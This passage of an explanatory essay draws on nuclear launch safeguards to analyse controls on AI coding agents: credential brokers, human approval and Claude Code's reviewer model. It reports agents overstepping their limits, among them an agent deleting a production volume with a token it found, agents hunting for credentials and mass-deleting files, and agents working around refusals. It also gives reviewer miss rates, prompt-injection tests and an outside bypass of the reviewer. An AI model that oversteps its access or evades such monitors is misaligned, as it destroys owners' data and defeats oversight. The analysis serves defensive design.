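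A related fault is the confused deputy, a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The engineer Norm Hardy coined the name in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save its debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file in that directory. The compiler overwrote the company's bills because it had permission to write to the file, even though the user didn't.

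Nobody tricked the PocketOS agent, so this is not quite the same fault. But the agent did use authority granted for one purpose (domains) for another (a staging repair). Railway's API could not detect this, because a token proves that a request is authorised but not what the authorisation was for. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

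### Building the lock

A PAL separates holding a weapon from being able to use it. The equivalent for software would separate running an agent from being able to delete things, and could work as follows:

1. The agent's machine contains no powerful token. A separate service, usually called a broker, keeps the token where the agent cannot read it.
2. When the agent needs something, it asks the broker for one action on one resource, such as adding a domain to the staging site.
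3. The broker compares the request with limits that the company set for this task. If the request fits, the broker issues a credential for that action and resource, valid for perhaps five minutes.
4. For anything destructive, the broker also needs approval from a person, who gives it through a channel the agent cannot reach.
5. The hosting company checks the action, the resource and the expiry time before it carries out the call.

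Railway's ordinary tokens can't be limited to a specific action, so in PocketOS's case the broker would have to make the call itself and return only the result. Project Navi, a company responding to a NIST consultation, proposed a similar design. It puts an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged "runner" in separate containers, and gives the agent only temporary permissions.

The table reruns the deletion with each measure added on its own.

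| Measure | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent gets its own token for staging only | The deletion goes ahead, because the agent still finds the old token |
| The domain token works only in the production environment | The deletion probably goes ahead, because the token can still delete volumes there |
| The domain token allows only domain changes | Railway refuses the call |
| The domain token expires after an hour | Railway refuses the call, unless the agent finds the token within that hour |
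| A broker holds every powerful token | The agent finds nothing on disk, and the broker refuses a request outside staging |
| A person must approve every deletion | The deletion stops if the person can see that the volume is the live one |
| API deletions take effect after 48 hours | The deletion goes ahead, but Crane can undo it |
| Recent backups sit with another provider | The deletion goes ahead, and PocketOS loses only the data added since the last backup |

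Companies are most likely to overlook the first row. Giving an agent a limited credential accomplishes little if the agent can also read a file that contains an unlimited one. Somebody has to find and revoke the old tokens first, and PocketOS did not know that the token its agent found was dangerous.

Human approval can also fail if the request misdescribes the action. By its own account, the agent thought it was deleting a staging volume. If it had written the approval request, the person would have read something like "delete unused staging volume" and might well have said yes. The request should draw on the hosting company's records of what uses the volume. Crane suggests making the caller type the volume's name, but an agent can do that too. His other suggestions, a text message or an email, work only if the agent has no access to the phone or inbox.

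The broker can also become a confused deputy, since it holds great authority and acts for an agent that has little. It therefore has to judge each request by the limits of the agent's task and ignore what its own token would allow. Railway ran into a version of this problem in October 2026, when an intruder broke out of the isolation around a customer build (the process that turns code into a running program). According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the intruder stole a credential that Railway meant only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system did not enforce that limit. It accepted the credential as belonging to a trusted client and let the intruder read records of other builds. After further exploits, the intruder obtained and decrypted secrets from up to 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000 of them.

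So the idea behind the PAL transfers to software if the lock sits where the action takes place and the agent can't reach another key. A PAL meets the first condition because engineers buried it inside the weapon. Cursor's guardrails, like the Minuteman lock, sat outside the thing they protected, and the agent's web request to Railway bypassed them. The second condition is harder to meet in software, because a company's computers hold many credentials and an agent can search them in seconds.

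Each release of a PAL code requires a deliberate decision, whereas a broker issues credentials by applying rules that somebody wrote beforehand. The broker can stop an agent on a staging task from touching production, but it can't prevent a mistake when the rules permit the action and the agent picks the wrong target. If the task had allowed the deletion of staging volumes, the broker would have allowed the agent to destroy a colleague's test data.

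### Recording who acts for whom

Railway's API could not distinguish the agent from the deployment scripts that companies have run for years. Several proposals would change this through authenticated delegation, in which a credential records which agent is acting, for which person and within what limits. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts that others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. Systems would check the identity again at every critical operation.

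That would help an investigator work out who did what and would catch an agent that someone had tampered with. Nobody had tampered with the one at PocketOS, so it would have passed. A provider could still use the identity to apply stricter rules to agents than to scripts, for example by refusing all deletions from agents. But Railway's token was a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. As long as a provider accepts these, an agent that finds one can act without identifying itself.

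NIST is still working on the subject. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent should prove that it acts on someone's behalf, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. The second question is harder because the appeal of an agent is that it works out its own steps, whereas a company can list every action of a backup script in advance. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, which have shaped a planned project to demonstrate working systems, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session at the Identiverse conference. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

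### Undo

Nobody can reverse a nuclear explosion, so the designers of PALs had to put all their effort into prevention. Software can also delay a deletion, which gives the owner time to cancel it before the data is erased. Railway has since added other ways to recover data. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes restoring a database to an earlier moment by creating a separate copy and leaving the current one alone, so even a mistaken restore destroys nothing. *Changelog #0308* (2026) describes isolated machines for agents, which can save the machines' files at a checkpoint before trying something risky. But customers can also connect these machines to their live databases, which gives up much of the isolation.

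An agent can safely do much more alone when its mistakes can be undone. In the earlier example, a wrongful deletion cost $20,000 and a false block cost $20, so a deletion should run only if the chance that it was wrong was below about 0.1%. If undo cuts the cost of a wrongful deletion to $200 of staff time, that threshold rises to 20/220, or about 9%.

That gain depends on somebody noticing the deletion in time. If one wrongful deletion in ten goes unnoticed until the window closes, the average cost of a mistake is 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,180, and the threshold drops back to about 0.9%. Crane noticed and contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. A company whose agent deletes a rarely used archive at five on a Friday afternoon may not notice until Monday at nine, 64 hours later, when the window has been closed for 16 hours.

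The agent must also lack the power to shorten the delay or delete the backups. Similar incidents followed the PocketOS deletion. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one that July and destroyed a database, which backups restored only in part. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is more than 400 files a second, so a person watching the screen could at best have saved some of them.

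Undoing an action cannot make leaked information secret again. After the October intrusion, Railway could cancel the stolen credentials but could not take back what the intruder had read. Prevention is still the main defence against actions that disclose information, and against payments and messages to outsiders that nobody can recall.

### False blocks and upkeep

Railway's choice of a delay over a confirmation step makes sense for the "always" half of the problem. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment systems rely on being able to authenticate with the API, send a command and see it run. A compulsory confirmation would have stopped every script that legitimately deletes volumes at night. With a delay, the script gets an immediate response and carries on.

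The delay is a problem when companies need data deleted at once, as they sometimes do when a customer exercises a legal right to erasure. Legitimate deletions can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 a Railway user, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that both the command line and the API confirmed the deletion of unattached volumes that were still there afterwards. The report doesn't connect this bug to the new delay, but it describes a false block that an agent could easily miss, because the agent receives a success message and moves on.

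Brokers and short-lived credentials interrupt more work. A five-minute token can expire halfway through a 40-minute database migration and leave the database worse off than before. If the broker goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. Human approval costs the most. At $20 per interruption, having a person approve 1,000 legitimate deletions a year costs $20,000, as much as the one disaster it may prevent. Human approval is easier to justify for the few deletions that nobody can undo.

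Somebody also has to keep track of the credentials. Until November 2026, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026), only the person who had created a workspace token could see or revoke it, so administrators could not see a token that a colleague had forgotten. Replacing a credential can break whatever depends on it. Railway's *Changelog #0314* (2026) introduced automatic restarts for services linked to a changed database password, but customers who typed the password in by hand still have to update it themselves. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* describes automatic revocation and tokens that scanners can recognise. A scanner that searches only public code would have missed the PocketOS token, which was in a file on a local machine.

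To shut out the October intruder, Railway invalidated every user's sessions and tokens on the evening of 21 October, including those of customers the intruder had not affected. Scripts that used those tokens stopped working until their owners supplied new ones. Railway also halted builds twice. The second halt began at 07:22 on 21 October, and some customers could not deploy their software again until 22:49 the next day, more than 39 hours later.

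## The two-person rule in missile launch crews

In the broker design above, an agent that wants to delete something also needs a person to agree. The US Air Force has long required two people to agree in the underground centres that launch its Minuteman missiles. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, with two officers on duty in each. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a launch from Delta One, a retired centre in South Dakota. Together with other published accounts, it gives this sequence:

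1. An alarm sounds, and a coded message comes over the loudspeakers.
2. The officers open a small red safe above the deputy commander's console. It has two locks, and each officer can open only one.
3. Inside are sealed authenticators, packets that contain a verification code. Both officers compare this code with the one in the order, and both must agree that the order is valid.
4. The safe also holds two launch keys. Each officer puts one into his or her own console. The commander reads out the codes, and the deputy checks and repeats them.
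5. They turn their keys together. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
6. The missiles launch once a second "vote" arrives from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

Accounts differ on whether the crew checks the message before or after opening the safe. The whole procedure takes less than five minutes. The 12-foot distance is a feature of the older consoles. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile launch control center*, officers at upgraded centres sit side by side and must turn four keys, presumably because one person can turn only two at once.

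### Votes and vetoes

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required at least two launch centres to monitor each missile and be able to cancel a command to launch it. A crew that saw signs of a launch command but had not authenticated an order had to start cancelling the command immediately.

A single vote still starts a timer, which the rules set at no less than 30 minutes on some missile systems and six hours on another. The missile launches when the time runs out, unless another centre has inhibited the launch. If an attack destroys every centre but one, the surviving crew can therefore still carry out its order. Any other centre that is intact has at least half an hour to stop a rogue crew. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions also gives customers time to intervene. Waiting is riskier for the missile crew, though, because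 an enemy missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

If only one centre could reach a missile, no other centre could inhibit its launch. The rules then required either that someone lock the missile's safety switch by hand or that the remaining centre remove its launch codes and keep only the code for inhibiting. If a crisis became serious enough to bring the launch codes back, a second crew moved into the same centre, and both crews had to authenticate the order.

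### Wrongdoers and mistakes

The two-person rule stops an officer who wants to launch without an order, and it can also catch one who misreads a message. As an example of a disloyal officer, a speaker at Stanford's *Insider Threats Panel* (2017) recalled that Chris Cooke of the Air Force had sold launch-code information to the Soviet Union.

An officer can stop a rogue partner just by not turning a key. Catching a mistake takes more work, because the officer has to read the message afresh and notice what is wrong with it. This difference, like the removal of the enable code from launch centres, helps explain why the Air Force could let one officer sleep. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* reports that a change in the mid-1970s cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third, with one officer resting during a 24-hour shift. The 1996 rules still allowed one officer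 to sleep, but required both to be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act whenever the authenticators were out, the blast door was open, a seal looked doubtful or most kinds of visitor were in the room.

### A genuine order that is wrong

Comparing codes can't catch a bad order from the president, because the codes will match. US policy has formally reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president since 1948. Wellerstein explains that the secretary of defense mainly advises, and that a determined president could bypass him. Wellerstein also concluded from a 2017 Senate hearing that the military had no formal procedure for handling a president who insisted on a bad order. The only remaining safeguard is that somebody might refuse, but Ana Garzon, a code controller in Air Force Global Strike Command, expects the crews' response to an authenticated message to be "automatic".

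One argument for leaving the decision to one person is that a president may have only minutes to decide. Another is that if two officials had to agree, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing either of them. Wellerstein takes both arguments seriously, but he is unimpressed by the claim that the system must be sound because nothing has gone wrong so far.

A company has the same gap if its second approver only confirms that a request came from an authorised user. If a manager tells an agent to delete the wrong database, the approver will allow the deletion because the manager did send the instruction.

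### How extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

The first is common causes of failure. Sagan's example is aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. He assumes that 40% of engine failures take out all the other engines too. Suppose that each engine fails on 1% of flights, a figure far too high for a real engine but easy to work with. An aircraft with one engine then crashes on 1% of flights. Adding a second engine lowers that to 0.8%, but adding a third raises it to 1.2%, which is worse than with one engine.

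A guard who joins the attackers is the security equivalent of an engine fire. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. It also describes the 1984 murder of Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards. Her security staff had been adding people to keep attackers out, and one of the killers was a recent addition.

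Sagan's second reason is shirking. Unlike engines, guards know that others are watching too, so each may take less care. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman is guessing, since a smaller group might have missed the switches too.

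The third is overcompensation, or taking more risk because a backup exists. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal, but the cold stiffened both seals.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. He changed one assumption in Sagan's model of shirking. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn assumed that each additional guard lowers it by 15% of its current value. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards succeed or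 fail independently, the force as a whole performs as follows.

| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn's assumption is more plausible, because many real sites have far more than six guards and seem to benefit from them. But both sets of numbers are invented, and Bunn recommends measuring performance with mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, ran a simulation in which traitors among the guards could make security fall as the force grew, and shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation alone did not backfire. The simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, so it can show their consequences but not how strong they are in practice.

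### Minot to Barksdale

The 2007 flight of six nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana was a real test of layers of human checks. Minot Air Force Base was sending cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base after removing their warheads. Six missiles hang from each pylon, and a live one looks the same from the outside as an inert one. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot decided to swap one pylon for another whose parts were closer to expiring. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' worksheets, so the crews fetched the original pylon, which nobody had prepared and which still carried six warheads.

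The table draws on that report, the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

| Who | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Storage crew | Check every missile before any other work began, which takes about 45 minutes | Did not check properly, while the tow team was already hitching up the trailer |
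| Tow team | Verify the payload | Did not |
| Deputy maintenance chief | Report any discrepancy | Noticed that the pylon was the wrong one and told no supervisor |
| Scheduling office | Verify the pylon's status before letting it move | Did not |
| Ground crew chief | Verify the payload before accepting it | Did not |
| Aircrew | Inspect all the missiles on both pylons | Inspected only the pylon with the inert missiles |

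About 25 people failed to do something that they should have done, and nobody missed the warheads for more than 36 hours.

Everyone at Minot believed that the missiles were inert, and this shared belief weakened every check, making it a common cause in Sagan's sense. Independent checks would almost never all miss the same live pylon. Some crews also told the Board that they had not taken "verify" to mean a physical check, so there may have been some shirking too.

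The Board's findings best fit a fourth mechanism, which Norman added to Sagan's list. When a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers bypass it. Crews at Minot had started doing two steps at once to save time. By 2007 they were marking inert pylons with a single sheet of paper instead of the placards and orange cones they had once used. The Air Force had also stopped requiring signatures and serial-number checks when bomber weapons changed hands, reasoning that these weapons stayed on base. Inspectors noticed none of this. Units knew about some inspections up to 18 months in advance and could put forward their best people.

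An AI agent that tries to get around a refusal resembles Norman's dedicated worker, but it needs only seconds to find a workaround, while the crews at Minot took years.

At Barksdale, the convoy crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. The check worked as soon as somebody carried it out.

### From mishandling to use

In the Air Force's defence, Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell told the committee that nobody had armed the weapons, that the pylon had no power and that American airmen had always had custody of them. The lapse had not brought anyone closer to setting off a nuclear explosion, which would have required deliberate steps that nobody took.

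That is a strong reply when it comes to using the weapons. A launch requires several people to act, so the missile stays in its silo if they are inattentive. At Minot the work went ahead unless somebody objected, so inattention let the warheads through. A company makes the same choice when it decides what its agent should do if nobody replies to a request.

The reply is much weaker on theft and sabotage. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the committee, pointed out that the pilots did not know what they were carrying, and Darnell conceded that he had meant only that the weapons never left the aircraft. Minot had posted no extra guards on the flight line because nobody knew there was anything to guard. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's study, explained that such guards keep people from deliberately setting off a warhead's conventional explosive, which would scatter plutonium.

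The clean launch record is also limited evidence of safety. Nobody has launched a Minuteman without authority in more than 60 years, but a gap that long could occur even if unauthorized launches happened once every 20 or 30 years on average. The locks and procedures are better grounds for confidence than the record.

### When a second person helps

A second person adds protection only if a single cause cannot defeat both people. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault took two managers to open. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves took both managers' families hostage. A court later acquitted one manager of taking part in the plot. Launch centres are miles apart partly so that one attack cannot disable them all. In software, the equivalent of the 12 feet between the switches is an approval channel that the agent cannot reach.

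The second person also has to pay attention, which is hard when nearly every alarm is false. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. A new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards no longer checked every one. Guards inside the building heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work. A company can measure an approver's attention by occasionally mixing in a harmful request that the system will not carry out. The approver must not know when to expect it. Years before the break-in, managers at Y-12 had told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target.

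Paying attention helps little if both people rely on the same misleading sign. The crews at Minot had trusted their worksheets, whereas the Barksdale crew looked at the missiles. Physical evidence can mislead too. The Minuteman rules had a two-person team inspect the seals on launch equipment at every crew change, but Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 common types of seal undetected, in about five minutes on average. A person approving an agent's action likewise needs to see information about the target that comes from the system holding it.

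Finally, the second person must be free to say no. Minot's deputy maintenance chief had the right information and kept quiet. Refusing can also be punished. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering just for asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

Refusals are easier to allow when a single refusal cannot block a proper order. If one launch crew refuses, other centres can supply the votes. Some cloud providers offer a similar arrangement, in which a set number of people from a larger team must approve a sensitive operation. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, two named people are both reachable only 81% of the time, but at least two out of five are reachable 99.95% of the time. However, an agent refused by one approver can try the other four. A possible remedy, based on the launch centres' power to inhibit, is to let any refusal cancel the request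 for the whole team until someone with authority over the agent has reviewed it.

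## Claude Code's permission prompts and the AI reviewer that replaced them

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first used the simplest kind of second key. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes, it asked a person before it wrote any file or ran any shell command. The programmer answering had the same job as the second officer in a launch centre, but might get a hundred permission prompts in an afternoon, whereas an officer may go a whole career without receiving a real launch order.

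Programmers soon stopped paying close attention, a problem that Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than danger, but the gap still suggests that people who read the plans were approving commands without reading them.

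Many users also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. These rules often covered a whole programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Norman had described this pattern, in which dedicated workers bypass a safeguard that slows them down.

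Inattention lets commands through a permission prompt, as it let the warheads through at Minot. The prompt looks fail-safe because nothing runs until somebody agrees, but approving takes one keystroke and work stops until the user approves, so the easiest response is to say yes.

Agents produce too much to read, so more diligence would not have solved the problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

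### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, which hands most approvals to a reviewer model, an AI model that judges another agent's proposed action before it runs. It became the default for individual and team plans in August and later for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents the current rules. An action goes through these steps:

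1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which can forbid an action, allow it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the reviewer.
2. Most file reading, and most editing inside the project folder, goes ahead without review. Users can inspect those edits afterwards and reverse them with version control.
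3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In its first stage, the reviewer gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it passes the action, the action runs.
4. If the first stage objects, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict.
5. If the reviewer still objects, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block.
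6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

If the reviewer doesn't return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, so this part of the system fails safe. When nobody is there to ask, as in an unattended run, the March design ended the run after too many blocks. Under the current rules, the action stays blocked but the agent continues with the rest of its work.

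Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly against honest mistakes and overeager action, in which an agent understands what the user wants and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 500 scenarios built around harmless tasks, sorts such behaviour into 24 types. The behaviour is hard to spot because the agent has no hostile intent and each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

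The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's own prose, because a capable agent can write a persuasive justification for almost anything, such as a claim that the user approved the step earlier. It doesn't see the results of tool calls either, since a web page or file might contain instructions from an attacker. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

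If the agent deletes job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the restriction prevents the reviewer from telling whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

### Two stages, two kinds of error

Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then the two stages together.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
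| Missed dangers among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed dangers among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage made the reviewer less strict, because an action runs if either stage allows it. Of every 10,000 proper actions, the second stage allows about 810 that the first stage had stopped. It also allows about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had stopped.

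Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. At the earlier costs of $20 for a false block and $20,000 for a wrongful action, the second stage pays for itself if fewer than about one in 1,300 actions is dangerous. But a false block in auto mode usually costs less than $20, because the agent tries another route without interrupting anyone. At $1 per false block, the break-even point is about one in 26,000, and the stricter reviewer looks more attractive.

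The twenty-block limit is one reason to have the second stage. With the first stage alone, a session of only proper actions would reach twenty blocks after about 235 actions, and the permission prompts would return; with both stages, this would take about 5,000 actions. An overly strict reviewer would therefore bring back the approval fatigue that auto mode is meant to prevent.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from nine misses in only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes actions that employees had caught and refused in real sessions on their own projects.

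In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent would force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The reviewer took the request as permission to overwrite it. Anthropic wrote in March that it had found no change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

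Under the current rules, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Saying only "You can force-push" is not enough, and one approval normally covers one action. These requirements help with "never" but make "always" harder to achieve, since the user has to spell out things that a human colleague would have understood.

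Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The reviewer looks for such limits in the transcript each time it judges an action. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and a limit is lost if its message is removed. Anthropic therefore recommends a "deny" rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

### The planted command

To compare the reviewer with people, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would block the same commands.

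The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

Fatigue explains only a small part of this result, because testers who had seen too few prompts to tire still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may never have read the prompts, and others may have read them without seeing the danger. Shorter sessions would help only a little with either problem.

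The setting probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer whose own customer database is at stake has a reason to read carefully. But the testers knew they were in a study, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were easier to recognise than a typical overeager action. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few careful people would catch nearly all of them or everyone would catch some.

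The study also measured only the "never" side of the always/never problem, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The 0.4% false-block rate from March suggests that Anthropic's reviewer is far from blocking everything, but that rate comes from a different test of an earlier version.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that a reviewer model is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the reviewer, and he asks for more confirmation from outside Anthropic. His request is fair, because Anthropic sells the product and gains when customers let it run for longer.

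### What a second human key adds

If the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous commands, it seems natural to require both the reviewer and a person to approve each command. Anthropic's totals are detailed enough to calculate what effect this would have had in the study.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
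| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the reviewer would have caught 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone. If their errors had been independent, people would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 16, bringing the total to roughly 953. Chance would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time, so people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. Perhaps some commands looked more harmless than others. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one harmless-looking command could account for much of the overlap.

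Adding the person raises the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If each wrongful action costs $20,000, the improvement is worth about $114 per dangerous command. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that comes to 11 cents per command. At $60 an hour, 11 cents pays for about seven seconds of somebody's time, which is too little for anyone to check a database command properly.

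The same table shows that testers approved 800 of the 937 commands (85%) that the reviewer would have blocked. This casts doubt on the last step of auto mode, in which permission prompts return after repeated blocks and a person takes over. If users respond to those prompts as the testers did, they will approve most of the dangerous actions they see. Real users may well do better, because these prompts are rare and come after a warning, but the study didn't test that.

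An agent can also try up to three versions of a dangerous command before the person takes over. If the reviewer missed each one 11% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would get through about 30% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the reviewer can see the earlier attempts.

People who have worked alongside an agent may be even less independent than the testers were. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate a policy with an AI agent's help. At each of four analytical decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

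Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a programmer who has spent an hour reading an agent's explanations is likely to find its next command reasonable too. Auto mode's reviewer never reads those explanations, so in this respect it is a more independent second key than the programmer.

### Real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode.

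This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. Users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rate for either mode. If, for example, the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

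The company's staff use auto mode by default, and it has stopped some alarming actions in their sessions. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test than an agent's own mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, its miss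 rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic had access to the shared ones while making the changes.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. All 720 attempts failed against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is weak evidence of how much the reviewer contributed. By contrast, the reviewer in OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

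Later in August an outside researcher found a way past Anthropic's reviewer, as Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

### Judging the command or its effects

Auto mode's reviewer relies mostly on the text of the agent's tool calls, much as the crews at Minot relied on paperwork. It can judge a script that the agent has just written, because the script's text is part of a tool call, but it usually can't see the contents of a script that was already in the project.

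*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so it might remove only temporary files in one project but the source code and its entire history in another. A reviewer that reads only the command sees the same text in both cases.

Their alternative, Caper, runs the command first in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. A reviewer model then receives a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed and whether it read any passwords. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

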